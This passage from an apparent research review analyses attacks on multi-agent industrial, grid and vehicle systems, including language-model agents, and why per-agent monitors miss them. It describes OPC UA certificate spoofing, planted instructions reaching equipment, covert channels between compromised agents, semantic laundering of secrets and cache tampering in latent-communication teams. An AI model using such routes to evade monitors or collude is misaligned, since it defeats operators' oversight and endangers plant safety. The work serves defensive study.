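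In the same review, Coulibaly and Hamlich write that a common microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, needs only 0.8 milliseconds to encrypt a one-kilobyte message but 180 to 400 milliseconds to open a secure connection. They call this delay prohibitive for an agent that sends ten updates a second. This is probably too pessimistic, because an agent that keeps the connection open has the delay only once. An agent on an unreliable wireless link may have to reconnect often, and for that case they note that resuming an earlier session takes 15 to 40 milliseconds.

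Robots that move in formation depend on messages to stay in position, so a false message can steer a robot into its neighbour. Radio links are also open to jamming, in addition to the man-in-the-middle attacks described earlier. Owoputi and Ray describe a protocol in which agents transmit at random moments so that a jammer can't predict when to interfere, although the agents may take longer to agree.

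### Identity and membership

An attacker who passes as a member of a network doesn't need to alter other agents' messages. In Ahmed's test network, for instance, the simulated attacker could join and publish data under a real agent's name.

Older industrial protocols such as Modbus offer little protection against this because their designers expected isolated networks, as Roepert, Dahlmanns and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing the Security of OPC UA Deployments*. The designers of OPC UA, a newer protocol for communication between industrial machines, did plan for security. A server, such as the one on a machine's controller, can require clients to sign their messages or to both sign and encrypt them. Each program also keeps a list of the certificates it trusts, which link a program's name to a cryptographic key. But all of this is optional. Operators can choose from seven sets of cryptographic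 methods, of which one provides no security and two are no longer secure.

Erba, Müller and Tippenhauer (2021), in *Security Analysis of Vendor Implementations of the OPC UA Protocol*, built working attacks on the lists of trusted certificates. The attacker requests a genuine server's name and settings, which the server gives to anyone on the network, then sets up a rogue server with the same details and a certificate that looks the same but contains the attacker's key. A properly configured client disconnects because this certificate isn't on its list, but a badly configured one accepts it, encrypts the user's password with the attacker's key and sends it to the attacker, who can decrypt it.

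If the genuine server also accepts unknown certificates, the attacker can log in to it with the password and relay traffic between the client and the server. The attacker can then change the sensor values that the client receives and the actuator commands that the server receives. Operators may notice nothing, because everything else passes through unchanged.

Erba and colleagues examined 22 commercial products and 26 client and server programs that they built from 16 software libraries. Seven of these 48 had no security features, 31 had incomplete security features or instructions that lead to an insecure system, and only ten had no problems. Of the 19 products with security features, 12 had unsafe instructions in their manuals. In ten of these manuals, the instructions are to let a new client send its certificate over an unauthenticated connection and then approve it. An attacker can send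 a lookalike certificate at that moment, and the operator would notice only by checking its fingerprint, a long string of characters.

These numbers need some care because Erba and colleagues had no access to the commercial devices and judged them from their manuals. They also counted all 12 client libraries with security features as vulnerable, including one that they couldn't get to work securely and another that they assumed lacked a trust list because they found no mention of one. Four others accept every certificate only in their demonstration programs, and a careful engineer can switch that off. The study shows that someone who follows the instructions can easily end up with an insecure system, but it doesn't measure how many factories have one.

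An earlier scan that Erba and colleagues cite is closer to such a measurement. It found configuration problems on 92% of the OPC UA servers publicly reachable over the internet, and 44% of those required no authentication. Operators who expose a server to the internet are probably less careful than average, so the figure for all factories may well be lower. Both results are several years old, and products have changed since. For example, the Honeywell product that Erba and colleagues examined had no OPC UA security, but Honeywell updated its documentation after they released a preprint, and the product now supports it.

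Operators can test their own servers instead of relying on such averages. Roepert and colleagues wrote a tool that finds OPC UA servers on a network, tries the default passwords printed in manuals, and lists the settings and permissions. They tried it on test installations and planned to try it in factories later.

Vehicles have a harder problem, because they have to assess unfamiliar vehicles they meet on the road. Owoputi and Ray describe a scheme that puts vehicles into groups and raises a group's reputation when its members' average opinion matches the road conditions. Rating groups instead of individual vehicles protects drivers' privacy, but the scheme offers little protection against collusion within a group.

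### Hosts and controllers

A host holds its agents' code, keys and often their logs, so an attacker who controls it can produce most of the effects described so far without touching the network.

Industrial hosts are harder to secure than office computers, partly because of their age. Kayan, Nunes and colleagues (2022) write in *Cybersecurity of Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* that operational technology lasts over 20 years, compared with three to five for office IT, and that it is hard to update and has barely any authentication. Rahman and Shafae add that the physical machine may still count as current when its software is long out of date, and that upgrading it can cost too much to be practical.

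Newer devices create a different problem because, as Kayan and colleagues note, a single device can now act as both a programmable logic controller, which runs the equipment, and the screen through which people supervise it. One break-in may therefore be enough to change the controller's behaviour and falsify what the screen shows, which an attacker would have to do separately if these were two devices.

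Agents in the field are also exposed to physical attacks. Coulibaly and Hamlich write that physical access to a small device lets an attacker copy its software, steal its model or change its configuration. Some microcontrollers can be permanently locked so that nobody can read out their memory, but the lock also prevents engineers from debugging the device. A factory that uses the lock may have to replace a faulty agent without finding out what went wrong.

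### Shared data, models and tools

Agents share some things, such as a design file, an electricity price or the server that relays their messages. Changing one of these can affect every agent that relies on it.

In 3D printing, software converts a computer model of a part into a printable file and then into a path for the machine to follow. Rahman and Shafae report that Sturm and colleagues grouped vulnerabilities by these stages, along with the machine, the raw material and the quality checks. Rahman and Shafae object that these are places to attack, not vulnerabilities, because a design file is a weakness only if a defence is missing. A factory that verifies the file's signature before each print is less vulnerable to tampering with that file.

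In power grids, the price of electricity is an input that many devices share. In *Distributed Internet-based Load Altering Attacks against Smart Power Grids*, Mohsenian-Rad and Leon-Garcia describe attackers who alter demand over the internet to overload circuits or cause other malfunctions. They can change the prices that automatic devices respond to, the commands a utility uses to switch customers' equipment on and off, or the software that distributes computing work between data centres and so determines where the power is used. If 20,000 electric cars that can each charge at 7 kW receive a false message at 6 p.m. that electricity is nearly free, and all of them start charging, demand rises by 140 MW, even though the attacker hasn't broken into any of the cars.

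A digital twin is another shared object, because several agents may act on its predictions. In *A Study on Cybersecurity Risks and Protections for Digital Twin Applications*, Mahmud, Creutzburg and colleagues consider false data injection and data tampering feasible attacks on a smart grid's twin, and propose countering them with machine-learning anomaly detection combined with a blockchain. A twin can thus be a target as well as a defence, which was its role in Ahmed's experiments.

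Many small industrial agents exchange messages through a central server, called a broker, using a lightweight protocol named MQTT. Coulibaly and Hamlich call this reliance on one broker an architectural weakness, because flooding the broker can cut off agents that are working properly. Vehicle groups can have a similar weak point. Owoputi and Ray discuss a framework that calculates how far to trust each vehicle and was successfully applied to cruise control and intersection management. For cruise control, one central authority keeps all the trust ratings, so its failure affects every vehicle that uses them.

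### Remote access and suppliers

Engineers connect from outside to maintain equipment, suppliers send software and updates, and companies copy production data to their offices or the cloud. An attacker who takes over one of these connections can use it to reach the other five surfaces.

Kayan and colleagues write that industrial networks once had no link to the office, so an attacker had to be on site, for example with a USB stick. In the modern factory they describe, one firewall separates the control station from the company's network and another separates that network from the internet. Boundary protection is weak when such barriers are missing or let through traffic they should stop.

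Kayan and colleagues attribute the most exploited weaknesses in industrial cyber-physical systems to weak boundary protection, with limited or badly defined security policies also contributing. They took this finding from three industry reports rather than measuring it themselves. Elsewhere they call the same weaknesses "most common", which is a different claim, because assessors may find an open connection at many sites without any sign that an attacker has used it. It is safer to conclude that weak boundaries are widespread than that they cause most attacks.

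Kayan and colleagues also note that research concentrates on detecting intrusions and anomalies, while the reports point to problems with boundaries and policies. The reports don't show that monitoring between agents is adequate, because assessors who look for ordinary network weaknesses may never ask whether anyone compares the messages agents send each other.

Kayan and colleagues built a taxonomy with several dimensions to study real incidents, combining features of academic and industrial schemes. They thought earlier taxonomies lacked some elements needed to examine such attacks.

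Suppliers can spread a weakness without an attacker. Several companies build their products on Codesys, an industrial automation software package. Erba and colleagues examined four of these companies and found that the manuals of all four gave the same unsafe certificate instructions as the Codesys documentation. They estimate that more than 400 device manufacturers rely on Codesys and could have the same problem. A factory that buys controllers from two makers for safety could therefore get the same weakness in both.

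Industry statistics suggest that the pressure on these defences is growing. Rahman and Shafae cite reports that manufacturing suffered 25.7% of all cyberattacks in 2023, more than any other industry, and that known vulnerabilities in industrial control systems rose by 50% between 2020 and 2021, compared with 0.4% for vulnerabilities overall. But the first figure doesn't show how many attacks reached a machine, and the second may partly reflect more people looking for vulnerabilities.

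### What language-model agents add on the plant floor

A language model is far too large for the small devices that run many industrial agents. Coulibaly and Hamlich's example microcontroller has 256 kilobytes of working memory. They also give 100 milliseconds as a typical limit for detecting faults while a process runs, and a large model on a distant server might not meet it. A language-model agent is therefore more likely to plan work or choose set points than to control a valve directly. It will usually run on a server, and if that server is outside the plant, the plant needs another connection across its boundary.

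The larger change is that ordinary text becomes a possible route to the equipment. OPC UA lets clients change values and call functions, some of which move actuators. If the factory team's third agent could write to an OPC UA server as well as issue work orders, a contractor's sentence about the cooling pump could stop the pump without a technician receiving an order. Fixing every flaw that Erba and colleagues found wouldn't prevent this, because the agent's certificate, like its login to the order system, is genuine. An old controller with hardly any authentication is even less likely to detect the attack, since it can't distinguish the agent's command from an engineer's.

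Such an agent is also harder to test. Kayan and colleagues describe industrial operations as deterministic, meaning that the same input leads to the same result, but a language model may respond differently to the same report on different days. An agent that obeys a planted instruction 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row.

Permissions offer more certainty than tests. Roepert and colleagues note that an OPC UA server can control access to each value separately. An operator could let the agent read every temperature in the plant but write only one set point, and have the controller reject values outside a safe range. A planted instruction could then do only limited damage, even if the model followed it. But this works only on servers that enforce such permissions, and the agent's plans could still mislead the people who read them.

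### Which surfaces recur in every sector

The table gives examples by surface and sector. A dash means the table has no example, not that such attacks are impossible or have never happened.

| Surface | Factories and process plants | Power grids | Vehicle or robot groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | Teixeira and colleagues made a laboratory water tank overflow. | Liu and colleagues simulated false meter readings. | – |
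| Messages between agents | Erba and colleagues intercepted traffic between OPC UA programs. | Ahmed sent neighbouring agents a false sharing factor. | Experiments cited by Owoputi and Ray disrupted robot formations. |
| Identity and membership | Erba and colleagues connected rogue clients and servers. | Ahmed built an attacker that could publish under a real agent's name. | Owoputi and Ray describe a reputation scheme that colluding vehicles can defeat. |
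| Hosts and controllers | The Stuxnet worm reached a nuclear facility's control systems. | Ahmed put false values into controllers' code. | – |
| Shared data, models and tools | Rahman and Shafae cite work on files and materials in 3D printing. | Mohsenian-Rad and Leon-Garcia describe false price signals. | Owoputi and Ray describe trust ratings kept by one authority. |
| Remote access and suppliers | Erba and colleagues found one supplier's unsafe instructions in four other vendors' manuals. | – | – |

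Messages and identity are most clearly a common problem, since all three sectors have examples and the attacks are much alike. A false sharing factor and a false robot position both work because the receiver has no independent way to check them. Sensors and hosts are almost certainly common attack surfaces too, despite the dashes in the table, because every cyber-physical agent needs both.

Shared data recur as an attack surface only in a looser sense. A signature can protect a design file because the approved version shouldn't change between prints. It gives much less protection to a vehicle's trust rating, which is supposed to change and can be distorted by false reports from other vehicles. A defence that works for one kind of shared data may therefore be useless for another.

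Remote access varies most between sectors. A factory has a boundary that its owner can guard, at least in principle, while vehicles that exchange radio messages with unknown senders have no such boundary. The reports that Kayan and colleagues used support strengthening boundaries, but this advice applies mainly to fixed sites. Reliance on suppliers is probably common to all three sectors, because vehicles and grid controllers also run software that their operators didn't write.

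Of the examples in the table, only Stuxnet was an attack on a working site. The others are experiments, simulations or analyses of designs, so they are better evidence of where an attack could succeed than of where attackers usually strike.

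## Why monitoring each agent separately misses attacks

Per-agent monitoring, in which each monitor checks only its own agent, catches an agent that breaks its own rules, such as a controller that proposes 150 kW when its limit is 120 kW. But some attacks don't break any agent's rules, or change each agent's behaviour too little to stand out. Others depend on information that a monitor never receives or that the attacker has falsified.

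### Valid steps that add up to a forbidden sequence

*Automatic Construction of Statechart-Based Anomaly Detection Models for Multi-Threaded Industrial Control Systems* (Kleinmann and Wool, 2016) describes a high-pressure steam pipe with two valves that regulate the pressure. An attacker closes one valve completely and opens the other. Both commands are legal, but in a certain order they put the pipe in a dangerous state. If each valve has its own monitor, each monitor records only one legal command, which gives no grounds for an alarm. Speed can matter as much as order. In a water network, opening or closing the main valves too quickly can cause a pressure surge that breaks many pipes at once.

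The same problem can arise with a single agent if its monitor judges each action separately. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was permitted on its own. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task only reduced this to 20 runs. A guard that kept a running total of disclosures prevented every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs.

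That agent's monitor needed only a memory, but when there are several agents, a monitor also needs to see what the other agents have done. Suppose a factory lets its agents tell a supplier about at most three idle periods a week, so that outsiders can't work out the whole production schedule. If three agents each disclose three different periods, each stays within the limit by its own count, but the supplier learns of nine.

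Rules about why an agent acts are harder to enforce. In another example from Pandey and colleagues, a scheduling assistant may say which times are free, but the reasons for busy times must not influence what it offers. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and it offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free, so each run looks fine, but the assistant's choice depends on the secret. Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any such leak, because each run obeys the rule when considered alone and flagging either one would be a false alarm.

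Nine language models also judged the assistant's steps one at a time. Eight never blocked the leak in 30 trials. The ninth blocked it three times, not much more often than it blocked a harmless version (once). All nine blocked an openly forbidden step every time. When the models were shown both runs together, eight recognized the leak in all 30 trials and one did so in 17.

These tests compare runs of the same agent, so a per-agent monitor that kept old runs could also pass them. They are evidence against judging each run in isolation, but they apply to teams only when the runs being compared belong to different agents. They also don't show that such leaks are common. Pandey and colleagues looked for this leak in 80 scheduling runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found none.

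*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) concludes that checks at isolated points in a workflow are structurally insufficient. This is true for rules about combinations of steps, but many useful rules, such as a battery's maximum power, concern only one step and can be checked there.

### Small deviations spread over many agents

Suppose 25 battery controllers each have a monitor that compares the battery's metered output with its expected output. The difference normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 kW, and a monitor raises an alarm when the output is more than 3 kW above expected. An attacker makes every battery deliver 0.8 kW more than expected, for a total excess of 20 kW.

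For one battery to set off its alarm, the noise has to add at least another 2.2 kW. If the noise follows a normal distribution, this happens 1.4% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 25 alarms goes off is

$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^{25} \approx 0.30$$

so the operator misses the attack about 70% of the time in any one set of readings.

A pooled monitor adds the 25 differences and divides the sum by $\sqrt{25} = 5$. If the batteries' noise is independent, the result also has a standard deviation of 1 when there is no attack, so the threshold can stay at 3. The attack raises its mean to

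$$\frac{25 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{25}} = 4$$

and the alarm goes off 84% of the time. False alarms are also rarer, because noise alone sets off the pooled alarm in about 0.1% of readings and at least one of the separate alarms in about 3%.

| Attack | Excess per affected battery | At least one separate alarm | Pooled alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20 kW from 5 batteries | 4 kW | over 99% | 84% |
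| 20 kW from 10 batteries | 2 kW | 83% | 84% |
| 20 kW from all 25 batteries | 0.8 kW | 30% | 84% |
| 5 kW from 1 battery | 5 kW | 98% | 2% |

Dividing the 20 kW among more batteries helps the attacker a great deal against separate alarms, but it doesn't help against the pooled alarm, which responds only to the total. *Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) reported that monitoring AI agents separately becomes less likely to catch any attacker as more agents take part.

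An attack may also reach the batteries one after another, so adding up their latest readings mixes affected batteries with unaffected ones. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review, describes a method that accounts for these delays when combining the data. This can make detection faster, especially when the signal is weak.

### How shared noise weakens pooling

The pooled alarm's 84% depends on the noise being independent, but nearby sensors tend to err together. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) gives the example of temperature or humidity sensors in the same region. On a hot afternoon, all 25 batteries may differ from their expected output in the same direction.

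Suppose the noise of every pair of batteries has a correlation of 0.2. The pooled value's variance then rises from 1 to

$$1 + 24 \times 0.2 = 5.8$$

and its standard deviation from 1 to about 2.4. If the operator leaves the threshold at 3, the alarm goes off in about 11% of readings without any attack. Resetting it to three of the new standard deviations, about 7.2, brings false alarms back down to 0.1%. But the attack still raises the mean only to 4, so the pooled alarm now detects it about 9% of the time. Even with thousands of batteries, this could not rise much above 11%, because the shared noise grows along with the signal.

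The separate alarms detect this attack about 24% of the time, but only because they raise more false alarms than the pooled monitor. If the operator also accepted false alarms in 3% of the pooled monitor's readings, the monitor would detect the attack about 42% of the time. Pooling is therefore still better here, but by much less than in the independent case.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, note that analysts can often transform correlated readings into independent ones if they know the normal correlations accurately. This doesn't help in the example, because an equal shift in every battery looks just like the effect of a hot afternoon. A thermometer the attacker can't tamper with could help. If temperature explained all the shared noise, subtracting its effect would raise pooled detection to about 93%.

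Correlation can also expose an attack. Suppose the attacker replaces battery 7's readings with yesterday's. The old readings pass battery 7's monitor, but they no longer rise and fall with those of the other 24 batteries. Halme and Koivunen discuss research on such changes, which affect the relation between sensors and may not show up in any one sensor's data.

### When a team average hides one agent

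The last row of the table shows the opposite error. One battery delivers 5 kW too much, and its own monitor will almost certainly notice. In the pooled value, those 5 kW become

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{25}} = 1$$

which is well within the normal range. The other 24 batteries contribute noise but no evidence. *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (2026), which studies radio receivers, finds that averaging dilutes an anomaly at a single receiver in the same way, while pooling $N$ receivers multiplies the signal by $\sqrt{N}$ when all of them are affected.

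An average can also hide a rogue agent in a language-model team. If a dashboard shows only the mean of ten suspicion scores, nine agents at 0.1 and one at 0.9 produce a score of 0.18, which looks safe.

Whether it is better to watch the largest individual signal or to add the signals together depends on how many agents the attack affects. With ten sensors, *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found that watching the largest signal was faster when one or two sensors were affected, and adding the signals was faster when three or more were. In *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks*, Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead (2024) describe a similar division for large networks, where the threshold is roughly the square root of the total number of sensors. An operator can't know in advance how many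 agents an attack will affect, and an attacker who knows the monitoring method can choose a number that it is slower to detect.

Sums can also miss deviations in opposite directions. If one battery delivers 10 kW too much and another 10 kW too little, the deviations cancel out. Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead avoid this by adding the squares of the deviations, which are never negative. But a sum of squares is less sensitive than a plain sum to many small shifts in the same direction, such as the 0.8 kW attack.

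Halme and Koivunen suggest running one test for changes in a few streams alongside another for changes in many. Each test needs a slightly higher threshold to keep the total number of false alarms the same, but that is worth it to cover both kinds of attack. Keeping the separate monitors also preserves detail. In their review of language-model teams, Yang and colleagues note that a system-wide monitor may have only coarse logs of each agent, while a local one may have a detailed history of its neighbours.

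### Origins and limits lost on the way

A monitor can judge an instruction only by the information that arrives with it, and agents often shorten or rephrase what they pass on. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a company with a secret project called Titan. The research department's agent notes in an internal log, as it is allowed to, that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. The marketing agent reads the log and, following its instructions to keep customers informed, mentions the Titan fix in an email to them. Only the research department's records show that the name is confidential, so the marketing agent has not broken any rule it knew about.

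A filter could search outgoing emails for the word "Titan", but rephrasing defeats it. In another of Wu and Gong's examples, a fix to "Project Titan authentication" becomes a fix to a "flagship project" and then "improved login security". They call this semantic laundering, because the rephrasing keeps the information but drops the restrictions attached to it. The last version may be harmless, but a monitor that has access only to that version can't determine whether anyone has checked that it is.

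Delegation can remove limits in the same way. Suppose a plant manager lets the factory's planner stop a cooling pump for one hour to test it. The planner tells the work-order agent to stop the pump but leaves out the time limit. An attacker then blocks the message to restart it. The planner's monitor records a permitted test, and the work-order agent's monitor records a valid order from the planner. After two hours, neither monitor detects that the permission has run out.

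Wu and Gong prove that a check using only one agent's own data cannot reliably detect such violations if a harmless sequence of actions would look identical to that agent. This condition plausibly holds in the Titan case, since most project names aren't secret.

Wu and Gong also tested eight language models in workflows where each agent knew its own department's facts. The models broke the company's rules in 14% to 98% of cases, and more often when information crossed departments. Wu and Gong designed the scenarios to separate the relevant facts, so the rates suggest that this kind of workflow is risky but don't estimate how often ordinary office agents break rules.

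### Exchanges over channels that no monitor reads

A monitor may read every message between two agents and still miss information they exchange through a shared folder, the timing of their messages or the equipment they control. For example, a compromised battery controller could raise its output by 2 kW to send a one and leave it unchanged to send a zero. A second compromised controller could read the signal from the voltage on their shared line, and the message log would contain nothing suspicious.

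Even messages that the monitor reads can carry a second meaning. Yang and colleagues give the example of two compromised agents coordinating through messages that look harmless and follow the protocol. They found few controlled studies of leaks through timing or network side channels, so it is hard to say how practical these side channels are for language-model agents.

Some experimental teams of language models communicate partly without text. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results as vectors (lists of numbers) in a key-value cache. One agent can pass this cache directly to another, which saves the work of turning it into sentences and back. If the factory's first agent sent its reading of a contractor's report to the planner this way, a text monitor would have no summary to check.

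Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, attacked a four-agent team of this kind. They ran it on the same problems with and without malicious text and recorded how the text changed the internal vectors. They then added a similar change to the vectors in runs without the text. The team normally solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems. When the change was calculated with a simple method, altering a cache as it passed from one agent to the next reduced this to between 43% and 50%, while altering the internal state of two of the agents had almost no effect. With a more elaborate method, altering one of the handoffs reduced it to under 3%.

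These results come from the most damaging settings that Wang and colleagues found in their search. Their attacker also needs access to the system's internal data, such as through a compromised server, and an attacker with that much access may have easier options. The attack only made the team give wrong answers, which someone checking them could notice. Still, an operator who switches a team from text to vectors loses the text messages that most people would think to inspect.

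### Telemetry from a compromised host

Every monitor depends on its data, and a compromised device can supply false data about itself. According to Kleinmann and Wool, Stuxnet changed how centrifuges ran while sending normal status messages to the operators' screens.

Moving the monitor inside the device doesn't solve the problem. *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Adepu, Brasser and colleagues, 2018) discusses Orpheus, a monitor that runs in a controller's operating system and watches the control program's requests. An attacker who takes over the operating system can switch Orpheus off.

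Other controllers may still hold evidence of an attack. Adepu and colleagues describe a small paint factory in which one controller opens the valves for four colours and another weighs the can to determine when it is full. Suppose each valve normally lets through 0.5 kg of paint a second, so all four together fill a 20 kg can in ten seconds. An attacker takes over the valve controller, raises the flow of cyan to 0.75 kg a second and reports the usual 0.5. The can now fills in just under nine seconds. Comparing the reported flow with the weight shows that the report is false, which neither controller's data would show alone. If the attacker also cut the flow of yellow by the same amount, the total flow wouldn't change, so the attack would leave no residual, like some of the attacks on control signals described earlier.

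A central monitor also has this dependence. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes two detectors with the same rules, one inside a water plant's controllers and the other at the historian, the plant's central database. One attack stopped the historian from receiving data from a controller. If such an attack lasts long enough to disturb the physical process, one of the rules may still catch it. A monitor can also treat missing data as a warning, but must then distinguish attacks from ordinary network failures.

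### When local checks are enough

Local checks work well when an agent's own data can show that something is wrong. *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) describes checks that engineers added to the controllers of an experimental water-treatment plant. In one type, the controller compares the level in a tank with the water flowing in and out. If 2 litres enter every second and 1.5 leave, the tank should gain 30 litres a minute. A falsified level reading breaks this rule, whichever route the attacker took. Each controller runs its own checks in every cycle, so adding controllers doesn't overload a central computer. The check fails if the attacker takes over the controller or controls all of its readings.

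A system-wide limit can sometimes be split into local ones. If four batteries must never deliver more than 300 kW together, the operator can limit each to 75 kW. As long as each battery stays within its limit, the total can't exceed 300 kW, and the batteries' monitors don't have to communicate. This makes the system less flexible, since one battery can't deliver 90 kW even when the others are idle.

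Time can also compensate for weak evidence. The alarms in the example with 25 batteries use only the latest reading, like the method that Walter Shewhart introduced for quality control in the early twentieth century. Halme and Koivunen explain a later method, the cumulative sum, which collects evidence over many readings. To look for a shift of 0.8 kW, a battery's monitor takes each difference $x$ from the expected output, adds

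$$0.8x - 0.32$$

to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. In normal operation the total tends to fall back to zero. During the attack, it rises by about 0.32 per reading. An alarm threshold of 6.9 ensures an average of at least 1,000 readings between false alarms on that battery, and the total takes roughly 22 readings to get there. A pooled version with independent noise would need only about one.

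At one reading a minute, a single battery's monitor would therefore detect a day-long attack in about 20 minutes, but it would probably miss a five-minute one. This estimate assumes that the noise in successive readings is independent and that the designer has guessed the size of the shift correctly. Still, when attacks are slow and their damage builds up over hours, a better local monitor may be all an operator needs.

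Local checks can also work if they exchange a little information. Wu and Gong argue that linked checks can match a central monitor under several conditions. Each restriction must appear in at least one agent's records, extra facts must never turn a refusal into permission, and labels that travel with the data must identify the applicable restrictions for the next check. In the Titan case, a label on the log would make marketing's check query the research department's check before the email went out. However, the proof assumes that one agent's records are enough to establish each violation. It doesn't cover a secret that an outsider can infer only by combining harmless facts from two departments, unless someone has written a rule about that combination.

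Sometimes the simplest solution is to give an agent less information. The scheduling assistant can't leak the reason for a busy slot if it receives only a list of free and busy times. Pandey and colleagues point out that this removes the leak without a better monitor, although the assistant can no longer give help that requires the full calendar.

### When agents check one another

Interaction between agents can also make a system safer. The controller that weighs the paint provides an independent check on the controller that opens the valves. A single controller that ran both the valves and the scale could falsify both readings. Similarly, in Ahmed's microgrid experiments, neighbouring controllers eventually isolated an agent that sent them false values.

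This advantage disappears if the attacker can take over all the agents at once. Adepu and colleagues consider that unlikely in many plants because controllers come from different makers, sit in separate parts of the network or have a physical switch that blocks remote updates. These arguments are reasonable but don't hold everywhere. Two makers may rely on the same software supplier, as Erba and colleagues found, and an operator may leave the switches set to allow remote updates for convenience.

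Language-model agents can review one another's plans, and the benefit again depends on their independence. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of harmful plans. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a plan only

$$0.2^3 = 0.8\%$$

of the time. If they make the same mistakes, the figure is still 20%. Yang and colleagues warn that agents with the same model, prompt or source of evidence may agree for that reason alone. Three copies of one model that all read the first agent's summary would probably give the factory much less protection than a single different reviewer with access to the contractor's original report.

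## Evidence that monitoring across agents is missing

Worked examples can show how separate monitors miss an attack, but not how many operators rely on separate monitors. Several reviews describe the monitoring of agents as missing or weak, but the evidence behind these statements varies widely, and some of them are actually about security in general or how researchers run experiments.

### From recommendation to finding

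In 2015, Karnouskos complained that developers of industrial agents concentrated on core functions and left security for later. He recommended secure activity logs, real-time monitoring and anomaly detection. He also argued that the processes machines take part in need protection as well as the machines themselves, and that this requires monitoring behaviour across the whole system.

This is Karnouskos's view of what a secure system needs. He didn't survey operators or inspect sites, and few factories used agents in production at the time. He thought system-wide monitoring was "probably achievable to some degree" if only a few organizations control a process, but "a daunting task" if many collaborate. A company that owns all four batteries in the ring can collect all four logs itself. If four households own them, each has to agree to share data that shows when it uses power.

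In a 2022 survey, Owoputi and Ray wrote that malicious agents are hard to detect when they send harmful messages. They criticise some methods for rating vehicles in a platoon, a convoy that follows a lead vehicle, for examining each vehicle "in isolation" and ignoring how the vehicles communicate and cooperate. They also criticise a detector for cooperating vehicles because it considers attacks from only one communication channel. But the survey includes designs that combine data from several agents. In one, a central agent looks for abnormal behaviour among the agents that represent the machines on a production line. In another, decision agents reconstruct the state of the whole system from the partial reports of sensor agents. The survey therefore shows that only some of the published methods monitor agents one at a time, and it doesn't cover what operators have installed.

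*Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation* (2025), led by researchers at University West in Sweden, comes closest to claiming that monitoring is absent. It states that many agentic systems lack transparent techniques for auditing decisions, but it takes this from a general survey of agentic AI, not from factories. A decision audit records why an agent acted, so it may explain one agent's choice without showing what the other agents sent it. The researchers reviewed 46 articles, selected from 339 search results, and only about half of the 46 discussed cybersecurity in depth.

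By 2026, Yang and colleagues had counted only what researchers test and record. They warn that a failure in a benchmark doesn't by itself mean the same failure is common in deployed systems.

The table sorts the main statements by what they claim is missing.

| Source | Statement | Kind of claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnouskos | Developers of industrial agents often neglect security. | Not installed | His judgement of existing projects |
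| Karnouskos | A host may not notice one agent attacking another. | Cannot see | Reasoning about the host's position |
| Owoputi and Ray | Some methods rate each vehicle in isolation. | Per-agent only | Review of published designs |
| *Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation* | Many agentic systems lack transparent decision audits. | Not installed | Another survey |
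| Yang and colleagues | A local observer may miss behaviour that spans several agents. | Per-agent only | Analysis of published attacks and defences |
| Yang and colleagues | Evaluations rarely record how events depend on one another. | Not tested | Audit of 44 evaluations |

None of these shows how many operators lack monitoring between agents. The low scores Nguyen and colleagues gave security frameworks for timing and monitoring don't show this either, because they rate guidance documents rather than operators' systems.

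### A simulated factory with and without a detector

In *Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation*, the University West researchers also tested attacks on a simulated factory. They built two versions of it with CrewAI and LangFlow, two tools for building systems of language-model agents. Simulated sensors reported temperature, pressure, vibration and humidity, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had to decide whether the plant was operating normally and act on its decision. The researchers then flooded the system with traffic, injected false readings, replayed old ones and added inputs designed to mislead a model.

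Neither version detected any attacks at first. The researchers then added a neural network that had learned what normal sensor readings look like. With this detector, the CrewAI version caught 50% of the attacks and the LangFlow version 43%, both without false alarms. The researchers conclude that the detector caught "most attacks", which doesn't match these figures.

This phase had no separate detector, so the initial result of zero shows only that a small language model from 2024 was a poor substitute for one, at least with the instructions it received.

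The test may also have been very small. The LangFlow version classified 60% of all cases correctly. Together with the 43% and the absence of false alarms, this fits a test with seven attacks and three normal cases:

$$\frac{3}{7} \approx 43\%, \qquad \frac{3 + 3}{7 + 3} = 60\%$$

A larger test with the same proportions would give the same percentages. But if there were only seven attacks, catching one more would have raised the detection rate from 43% to 57%.

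The experiment provides little evidence about monitoring between agents, because the detector examined sensor readings and the researchers never compared it with a monitor that also followed the agents' messages. The LangFlow design had four parts (an input, a prompt, a language model and an output), so it was hardly a multi-agent system as Yang and colleagues use the term.

In the experiment, the researchers observed that small changes to the data could mislead the language model and get past the detector, so they recommend tracing where data came from and checking at the sensor whether an input is authorized. Neither of the two prototypes took these steps, but that doesn't show how often real factories omit them.

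### What 44 evaluations recorded

Yang and colleagues reviewed 197 works and identified 44 that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. For each of the 44, they noted the most detailed evidence that the evaluators used.

| Most detailed evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Full trace of the run | 20 |
| Messages or actions of individual agents | 20 |
| Outcome of each episode | 2 |
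| Final output | 2 |

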